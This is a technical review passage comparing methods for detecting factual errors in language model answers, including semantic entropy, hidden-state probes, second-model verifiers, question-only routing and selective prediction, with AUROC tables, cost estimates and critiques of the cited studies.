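| Detector | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent |
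|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.465 | 0.913 | 0.461 | 0.851 |
| Token probability | 0.570 | 0.767 | 0.556 | 0.741 |
| P(True) | 0.722 | 0.836 | 0.607 | 0.740 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.748 | 0.891 | 0.749 | 0.882 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.831 | 0.934 | 0.784 | 0.884 |

Semantic entropy was the best untrained detector of inconsistent errors but the worst detector of self-consistent ones. Its average on self-consistent errors was a little below 0.5, as the calculation of $B$ predicts when some correct answers vary. The probes also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance, even when trained on the other dataset. The model's own hidden states therefore clearly contain some information about these errors that the spread of answers lacks, though Tan and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that they may not contain enough to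 detect them.

For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, more than nine tenths of the probe's lead over semantic entropy comes from self-consistent errors. On these errors, semantic entropy scored 0.522 and the probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.792. On inconsistent errors, they scored 0.923 and 0.927. Weighting these scores by the 21% share of self-consistent errors gives totals of 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.90 for the probe.

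On TriviaQA, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors better than a probe trained on SciQ did, but the probe was much better at detecting self-consistent ones. By the same rough calculation, using the averages in the table, the probe would do better overall once self-consistent errors made up more than about 7% of all errors. Kossen and colleagues found that sampled semantic entropy did better than probes tested on datasets they weren't trained on, but they used other models and a higher temperature.

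These totals probably overstate how well the probes would work in practice. Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, while an operator would have to train one probe on a mixture. If most errors in the mixture were inconsistent, the probe might learn mostly to detect the model's uncertainty, which is absent from self-consistent errors.

### Checking against a second model

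Xue and colleagues estimated the ceiling for agreement formulas with a trained network, which can't detect self-consistent errors either. Its only input was the matrix of comparisons between sampled answers. If all the answers mean the same thing, every entry is close to 1 whether they are right or wrong, so no function of the matrix can tell the two cases apart. The estimated ceiling doesn't apply to a text-only classifier that also reads the question, because it could learn which topics the model gets wrong.

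Xue and colleagues therefore added samples from a second model, the verifier. They computed the average dissimilarity among the first model's answers, $D_{\text{self}}$, and the average dissimilarity between its answers and the verifier's, $D_{\text{cross}}$, and combined them:

$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{cross}}.$$

If the first model answers "aluminium" ten times and the verifier answers "magnesium" eight times and "aluminium" twice, $D_{\text{self}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the score is 0.4 instead of 0. If the verifier were always right, one minus $D_{\text{cross}}$ would be the probability that a sample from the first model is correct. A weaker verifier gives a noisier estimate of that probability.

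With a suitable $\lambda$, this sum did nearly as well as a network trained on both sets of comparisons. Xue and colleagues also tried a version that uses the verifier on only some questions. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on TriviaQA and SQuAD and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

This version uses the verifier only when the first model's answers show moderate agreement. It accepts answers with strong agreement, so it misses self-consistent errors unless the verifier's range extends to full agreement. An operator concerned about these errors should also check a portion of the unanimous answers.

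Tan and colleagues instead use the second model as a verifier, which processes the question and the first model's answer without generating any text. A second probe takes the verifier's hidden state as input. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' outputs. They choose the weight $\lambda$ on the verifier's probe using validation questions.

When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the second model raised their average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.831 to 0.885 on TriviaQA and from 0.784 to 0.843 on SciQ. The gains were larger when probes were trained on the other dataset, from 0.748 to 0.834 on TriviaQA and from 0.749 to 0.822 on SciQ. Results on inconsistent errors also improved slightly in nearly every case.

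A preprint by Tan and colleagues separates the verifier's contribution from the original model's for self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. The model's own probe scored 0.825 on these errors.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
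| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

With a large verifier, the original model's hidden states were almost unnecessary, so the method then works mainly because a model with ten times as many parameters has learned more facts. A useful baseline, which Tan and colleagues don't report, would be to have the larger model answer the question and compare the two answers. The small verifiers are better evidence of what a second model adds. Used alone, each did slightly worse than the original model's probe, but combining the two improved the result, so the two models' hidden states must contain partly different information.

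Both kinds of cross-model check depend on the models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested whether five other models repeated 4,638 self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on TriviaQA. Elsewhere they count 6,531 such errors for the same model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on 5.4% of the 4,638 questions, and Qwen2.5 72B did so on 14.2%. On SciQ, the overlap ranged from 13.3% to 28.7%.

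These figures understate how often models share a misconception, because an error counts as shared only if the second model repeats it in all 15 samples. A verifier that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time would repeat it in all 15 samples only 21% of the time, so the error would usually not be counted, even though most of the verifier's samples would agree with it. Models from the same family are also more likely to have similar training data, which may be why Tan and colleagues found that verifiers from another family worked better.

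### Fabrications that follow other fabrications

In a long answer, a model may also build on a false claim it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy is worse at detecting such follow-on claims. Four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long answers to factual prompts, and Anthropic's Claude checked each claim using web searches. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim made the next one more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the largest.

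Chakrabarti then compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt. An NLI model classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the claim's score was the entropy of these three labels. The table shows the average score for the first unsupported claim and for the unsupported claims that directly followed it.

| Model | First unsupported claim | Follow-on claims | Drop |
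|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

The lower scores affect most of the fabrications, since 10,900 were follow-on claims and only 2,858 were first claims. Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model is uncertain when it first invents something, then treats the invention as settled. Consistent with this, the entropy of its next-token probabilities fell by half within one token of the start of the false claim.

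However, the 25 comparison answers started again from the prompt and did not contain the original false claim, so the model was not committed to that claim when it generated them. The scoring method may explain the drop better. If a model invents a prize and then a year in which someone won it, probably none of the other 25 answers mentions that year. All 25 then neither support nor contradict the claim, so the entropy is zero, as it would be if all 25 supported it. A score based on the share of answers that support the claim, like the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT, would distinguish these cases. The lower entropy is therefore weak evidence that the model consistently repeats follow-on errors. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it gives no AUROC, and Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have compared detectors directly.

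The paper's theoretical argument is more general. Let $p_M$ be the model's token probabilities and $p_O$ those of a stronger reference model, and let $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$. When tokens are drawn from the model,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \text{Var}[\delta].$$

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" and argues that detectors based only on the model's own probabilities miss it, because it depends on $p_O$. Nobody can calculate the variance from $p_M$ alone, but it can still correlate with the model's entropy. In Chakrabarti's data, the two rose together at the start of a fabrication. How well a model's own uncertainty predicts its errors remains an empirical question.

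### Whether hidden states contain more information

The probes' success on self-consistent errors seems to support Liang and colleagues' argument that hidden states must contain at least as much information as answers. If two questions have the same distribution of meanings but one answer is right and the other wrong, no method that uses only that distribution can separate them. A probe could still separate them if their hidden states differ.

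A model's hidden states might still not differ in a way related to truth. If the model learned the false claim that aluminium is the lightest structural metal in the same way that it learned the capital of France, the two hidden states might contain nothing that marks the first claim as false.

A hidden state can also contain information that a probe cannot use. Suppose two entries of a hidden state are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is correct exactly when the entries are equal. Together the entries determine whether the answer is correct, but every linear probe on them has an AUROC of 0.5. Likewise, with the model's weights fixed, the text of the question determines all the hidden states and the whole distribution of answers, so it contains at least as much information as either, but nobody would expect a logistic regression on its letters to predict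 correctness better than ten samples do.

A probe also usually reads the hidden state at only one token position. That state determines the probabilities of the next token, but the rest of the answer depends on hidden states at other positions, some of which the model computes only after choosing earlier tokens. Sampling runs all of this computation for each sample, while a probe at the end of the question has to predict the result from a single vector. If the model works through several steps before answering, that vector may not yet contain the result in a simple form.

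Liang and colleagues tested how much information a trained classifier could use. For Llama 3.1 8B and the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, they started with features from the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers. They then added token probabilities, hidden states and finally the separate updates from the model's components, which add up to the hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for predicting correctness, averaged over the three models.

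| Features available to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| Adding token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| Adding hidden states | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| Adding component updates | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

The gains are real but small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the gain on PopQA came from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, where AUROC rose from 0.922 with meanings alone to 0.965 with hidden states. For the base version, it rose only from 0.909 to 0.912. Extra features sometimes lowered the score. An ideal classifier would ignore useless inputs, so these drops show that the information present in the features differs from the information a trained classifier can use.

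The classifier with hidden states also had the features from the 20 samples, so the experiment measures what hidden states add to sampling, not how probes compare with it. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, hidden states added most on errors where the token probabilities were high, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' results on self-consistent errors.

Liang and colleagues also split the last token's hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that barely affects them. The second part predicted correctness well on its own, but adding it to the first part barely improved the predictions.

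### Correct answers that the model almost never gives

Stronger evidence that hidden states contain knowledge missing from the output comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. The knowledge measured by a score $S$ is

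$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\bigl(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr).$$

If a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers, they form six pairs, and a score that ranks four of them correctly gives $K_q = 0.67$. $K_q$ is close to an AUROC within a single question. Recognising difficult questions doesn't raise it, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its token probabilities.

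Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician is signed to and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, they generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and used a language model to mark all the answers. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it to the candidate answers.

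The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability normalised for length, and P(True). The probe beat the best external score on all three models, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, and Gekhman and colleagues don't know why it varies so much.

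On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 independent samples, the model's probability of generating it is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. A random score would rank the reference answer first among 100 candidates 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain this result if most questions had that many different answers.

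Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave a 12% relative improvement in accuracy over greedy answers. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy would improve by a further 40% if the model generated the correct answers that the probe would rank first. Drawing more samples is an impractical way to find the right answer to the questions where the model doesn't generate it.

Part of the probe's margin over the external scores may come from the labels instead of the hidden states, because the probe was trained on marked answers and the external scores were not. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. The added reference answers came from a database, so the probe may have responded partly to their form. The study covers only four relations, one phrasing per question, and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters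 from 2023 and 2024.

Hidden knowledge is also different from a self-consistent error. A model's 1,000 wrong answers may include hundreds of different names, in which case semantic entropy would correctly be high. If every answer is the same wrong name, the probe has no other candidate to rank it against. To use the model's hidden knowledge in that case, a system would need another source, such as a second model or a search engine, to supply the correct answer.

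## Cost, access and combining the two methods

Sampling adds to the cost of every question, while most of a probe's cost comes from marking answers in advance. Which method is cheaper therefore depends largely on how many questions a system answers.

### Counting the computation

A system that generates ten samples in addition to a greedy answer produces eleven answers instead of one. Gabriel and Wang therefore estimate that a score that needs only the greedy answer uses about 1/11 as much computation for generation as sampling does. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

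The system then has to compare the samples. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and testing each pair for entailment in both directions takes 90 checks. Graph scores such as Deg and EigV use every pair. The greedy clustering in semantic entropy usually needs fewer, because it compares each new answer with one member per cluster until it finds a match. It compares nine pairs if all ten answers mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ. Clusters of six, three and one take 12 to 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers. These checks take little compute with a small NLI model, but with a large language model as the judge they may take more than generating the short answers did.

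A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries needs 4,096 multiplications. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token, so the probe adds about one two-millionth to the computation for a single token.

The difference in computation can be even larger for long answers, where a sampling method may have to generate new text for every claim. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested probes on models of up to 405 billion parameters and reported that the probes used up to 100 times less computation than methods that need many samples.

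### When a probe pays for itself

Let $L$ be the number of marked answers a probe needs, $c_L$ the price of marking one, and $c_S$ the amount that sampling adds to each question. If the probe's own running cost is negligible, it becomes cheaper than sampling after

$$n^* = \frac{L\,c_L}{c_S}$$

questions. With invented prices of $0.50 per label and $0.005 per question for sampling, 256 labels cost $128 and the probe pays for itself after 25,600 questions. A service that answers 2,000 questions a day gets there in 13 days. One that answers 50 a day needs about 17 months, and the operator may well have changed the model by then. If the service covers eight unrelated subjects and each needs its own 256 labels, the break-even point rises to 204,800 questions.

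The price of a label can change this result greatly. If reference answers already exist, a language model can mark the answers. At half a cent per answer, 256 labels would cost $1.28, and the probe would pay for itself after only 256 questions. Without reference answers, the labeler has to look up the facts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to check names, dates and citations through web searches, which they describe as expensive. When they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, this procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

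A new model requires a new probe, because its hidden states are different, but it may not require new labels. Obeso and colleagues trained one probe for Mistral Small 24B on text written by that model and another on text written by Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.02. An operator could therefore run old labeled answers through the new model and train a probe on the resulting hidden states. This doesn't work for a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question. That probe predicts whether the new model will answer correctly, so its labels must come from the new model's own answers.

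A semantic entropy probe needs no correctness labels, but every training question needs a full set of sampled answers. If sampling takes the same compute per question in training as in use, the probe recovers that compute after replacing sampling on as many questions as it was trained on, which is 2,000 for Kossen and colleagues' short answers.

These sums leave out how well each method detects errors. If an undetected error costs $1, sampling recovers its cost of half a cent per question by catching one more error than the probe in every 200 questions. The sums also leave out the labels needed to choose a threshold for refusing questions, but both methods need those.

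### Cheaper scores from a single answer

Gabriel and Wang compute first-token confidence from the 100 most likely candidates for the greedy answer's first meaningful token:

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. The score is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. Three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, which gives a score of about 0.8.

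First-token confidence had a slightly higher average AUROC than agreement among ten samples. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67. Combining them in a logistic regression raised AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone and required ten extra generations per question.

First-token confidence can miss uncertainty that appears later in the answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D begins both answers with the same token, so its first-token confidence could be close to 1 even though half of its samples would be wrong. Using the highest token entropy in the answer would detect the uncertainty at the last letter.

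Obeso and colleagues tested a score of this kind on TriviaQA. They also tested a probe with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights added to the language model itself. The table shows AUROC.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.902 | 0.812 |
| Token entropy | 0.938 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.918 | 0.948 |
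| Probe with adapters | 0.965 | 0.983 |

On the smaller model, token entropy, which needs no training, beat both semantic entropy and a linear probe trained on about 25,000 texts. On the larger model, the linear probe outscored token entropy by more than 0.10. Li and colleagues also found that probes had their clearest advantage with this larger model on this dataset. The two results support each other, but neither shows that the advantage extends to other large models.

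The adapters improve detection but change what the model writes. Their AUROC on long answers from the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged. To limit the side effects, Obeso and colleagues penalized changes to the model's token probabilities during training. With a strong penalty, the AUROC on long answers from the 8-billion-parameter model was still 0.89, and a judge preferred the adapted model's responses to the original's 52.8% of the time, so their quality had hardly changed.

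### Flagging a question before the model answers

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a question-only probe while the model is still writing and using it to route questions. If the predicted risk is low, the user gets the model's answer with no delay. If it is high, the system sends the question to a stronger model or a search engine.

The detector is a small neural network that takes hidden states from a middle layer as input. One version was trained on the question alone, and another on the question and answer together. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA.

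| Model | Semantic entropy | DRIFT, question only | DRIFT, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.888 |

The question-only version also beat semantic entropy for all three models on two other sets of open questions, by 0.007 to 0.088. The smaller leads may not be real, because Bhatnagar and colleagues reported the best layer for each setting, and semantic entropy has no layer to choose. They also had many labels, with about 31,000 marked answers per model for TriviaQA. When they fixed the layer and tested on new datasets, most question-only scores were between 0.72 and 0.88.

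Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detectors add less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token. That figure fits only their smallest detectors. The largest network they list has 37 million parameters, about 0.5% as many as a 7-billion-parameter model, and the transformer version processes every token of the question. The added computation is still negligible compared with generating ten samples.

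The paper's evidence for the router is a curve showing how accuracy rises as Qwen2.5 refuses the questions with the highest predicted risk, rather than a test that sends those questions to a stronger model. Accuracy starts at 85.7% with no refusals and reaches 95.6% when the model answers 60% of the questions. But the paper lists Qwen2.5's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%. At that accuracy, even a perfect detector could reach only 94.5% (56.7/60) with the same share of questions answered. The curve can't describe those TriviaQA answers, so it doesn't show how much the router would gain.

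Testing the router with the actual large model matters because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Suppose a small model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and the router sends 40 questions to a large model, including 30 that the small model would have got wrong. The small model answers the other 60 and gets 50 right. The probe's AUROC is the same whether the large model gets 32 or 16 of its 40 questions right, but the total is 82 in the first case and 66 in the second. In the second case, the operator has paid for 40 expensive answers to gain six correct ones.

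Obeso and colleagues did run a complete system, though it refused doubtful questions instead of passing them on. It monitored each token as the model generated it, and stopped the answer with "I don't know" if a score crossed a set threshold. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B without monitoring attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this tradeoff impractical.

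### What access each method needs

| Estimator | Access to the answering model | Extra work per question | Marked answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score or discrete semantic entropy | Text | About ten samples and their comparison | None |
| First-token confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | None |
| Accuracy probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Hundreds or more |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Almost none | None, but ten samples per training question |
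| Probe on a substitute model | Text | One pass through the substitute | Hundreds or more |

Customers of a commercial service can usually draw samples. The only other method in the table certain to be open to them is a probe on a substitute model. The substitute runs on the customer's own hardware and processes the question and the finished answer, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. Obeso and colleagues tested adapter-based probes on five models and found that AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the text came from another model. Larger substitutes did better. A substitute has to process the whole answer but doesn't generate any text, so this normally takes much less computation than drawing ten samples from a model of the same size.

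A customer who sees only the model's text output could also train a classifier on several sampling scores. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 features, including semantic entropy, agreement between rephrased questions, and agreement between direct and step-by-step answers. The full version called the model about 30 times per question. A smaller version with five calls and four features scored 0.780, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone.

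Most of that gain may come from recognising which dataset a question came from. Bera and colleagues pooled seven question sets with error rates between 27% and 85%. Based on the sizes and error rates they list, a rule that used only the dataset's identity would have an AUROC of about 0.78, the same as the five-call version. They also rescaled every feature separately for each dataset, so a semantic entropy of zero becomes a different number in each, which makes the dataset easy to identify. Within single datasets, the full classifier scored only 0.54 to 0.75. It used token probabilities as well as text. The labels came from comparing sentence embeddings, which can label a wrong answer as right.

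### Semantic entropy and probes in selective prediction

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested sampling, probes and combinations of them in systems that may refuse to answer. They used four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions rewritten without answer options. The models answered at temperature 0.1, and semantic entropy used ten more samples at temperature 1. A language model graded the answers.

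Phillips and colleagues trained an accuracy probe and a semantic entropy probe, both logistic regressions on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They trained each probe on 700 questions per dataset, with 150 more for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. They combined two scores using another logistic regression. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models. The rows for combinations were calculated from the paper's results for each model.

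| Estimator | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy and accuracy probe | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Both probes | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |

Semantic entropy was the best single score on all three datasets. In the results Phillips and colleagues report, combining the accuracy probe with sampled semantic entropy did better than semantic entropy alone in only five of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, and on average it did worse on BioASQ and MedicalQA. Their statement that adding the probe consistently improved AUROC over the entropy scores alone is therefore wrong for sampled semantic entropy.

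On TriviaQA, combining the two methods improved the score for Qwen3 4B but lowered it for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with semantic entropy alone. For Qwen, semantic entropy scored 0.844, the probe 0.888 and the combination 0.910. Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including wrong ones, and the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. For Llama, semantic entropy scored 0.884 on its own and 0.863 with the probe added.

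With Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, semantic entropy scored 0.772 and the probe 0.569, but their combination scored only 0.628. A combination should not normally do worse than its better part, because the regression can give the weaker score almost no weight. The likely cause is that Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the combining regression on the same 700 answers. With thousands of inputs, a probe fits its training answers much better than new ones, so the regression gives it too much weight. They acknowledge this bias and call it mild, but here the combination scored 0.144 lower than semantic entropy alone.

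A standard remedy is to divide the training answers into five parts, train a probe on four of them and score the fifth, and repeat until every answer has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The combining regression is then trained on those scores. This requires five more probe fits but no extra labels.

### Strict limits on errors

Phillips and colleagues also measured whether a system could keep to a chosen error rate. For each target $\alpha$, they used the 150 threshold-setting questions to find the loosest threshold at which no more than a share $\alpha$ of the accepted answers were wrong. They then measured the actual error rate $R(\alpha)$ on the test questions. Their target calibration error is the average gap between the two over targets from 5% to 30%:

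$$\text{TCE} = \operatorname{mean}_{\alpha}\,\lvert R(\alpha) - \alpha\rvert.$$

Semantic entropy can't rank answers that all have zero entropy. Suppose 50 of 100 answers have zero entropy and ten of those 50 are wrong. Any threshold accepts all 50 or none, so the system can't get its error rate below 20% while still answering anything. A probe can rank those 50 answers. If it picks out 30 with only one error among them, the error rate falls to 3.3%.

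Ministral 8B's results on BioASQ fit this pattern. With entropy scores alone, the error rate stayed above 15% unless the system refused to answer nearly every question. Adding the probe brought the error rate below 15% at useful levels of coverage and lowered the target calibration error from 0.071 to 0.061. But AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791, so a comparison based on AUROC alone would have missed the benefit.

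The benefit depended on the dataset and the model. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the target calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.084 to 0.053, mainly because of a large improvement for Gemma 3 4B. On BioASQ it raised the error from 0.109 to 0.156, mainly because of Qwen. These figures are also noisy, since a 5% error rate means only three wrong answers if a system answers 40% of 150 test questions. The measure is hard to interpret on MedicalQA, where the models were right at most 23% of the time, because a system that refuses every question counts as having the model's full error rate.

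### When a combination is worth its cost

Combining sampled semantic entropy with an accuracy probe requires ten samples per question for the entropy, plus access to hidden states and marked answers for the probe. Phillips and colleagues say their gains need no computation beyond a single forward pass (one run of the text through the model). That is true of combinations that use token probabilities or the semantic entropy probe, but not of those that use sampled entropy.

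The combination of the two probes needs less compute, since each new question takes only one pass. On TriviaQA the probes nearly matched sampled semantic entropy (0.824 compared with 0.826), but they did worse on the two medical datasets. Training them still took 700 marked answers and 7,000 samples per model and dataset.

The full combination makes the most sense when the model often repeats its errors, the probe has been tested on the kind of questions users ask, and the system has to meet a strict error limit. If the probe performs close to chance on those questions, it adds noise at best, and the labels would be better used to check the threshold for semantic entropy.

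An operator could reduce the cost by running the probe on every question and sampling only when the probe's score is close to the threshold. If that applies to 30% of questions, the system draws an average of three extra samples per question instead of ten, which cost $0.0015 at the invented price above. Agreement among ten samples is not enough reason to accept an answer that the probe marks as risky, because the model can repeat the same error in every sample. Those answers need to be checked with a second model or a search. Phillips and colleagues did not test such a staged system, so its accuracy has yet to be measured.
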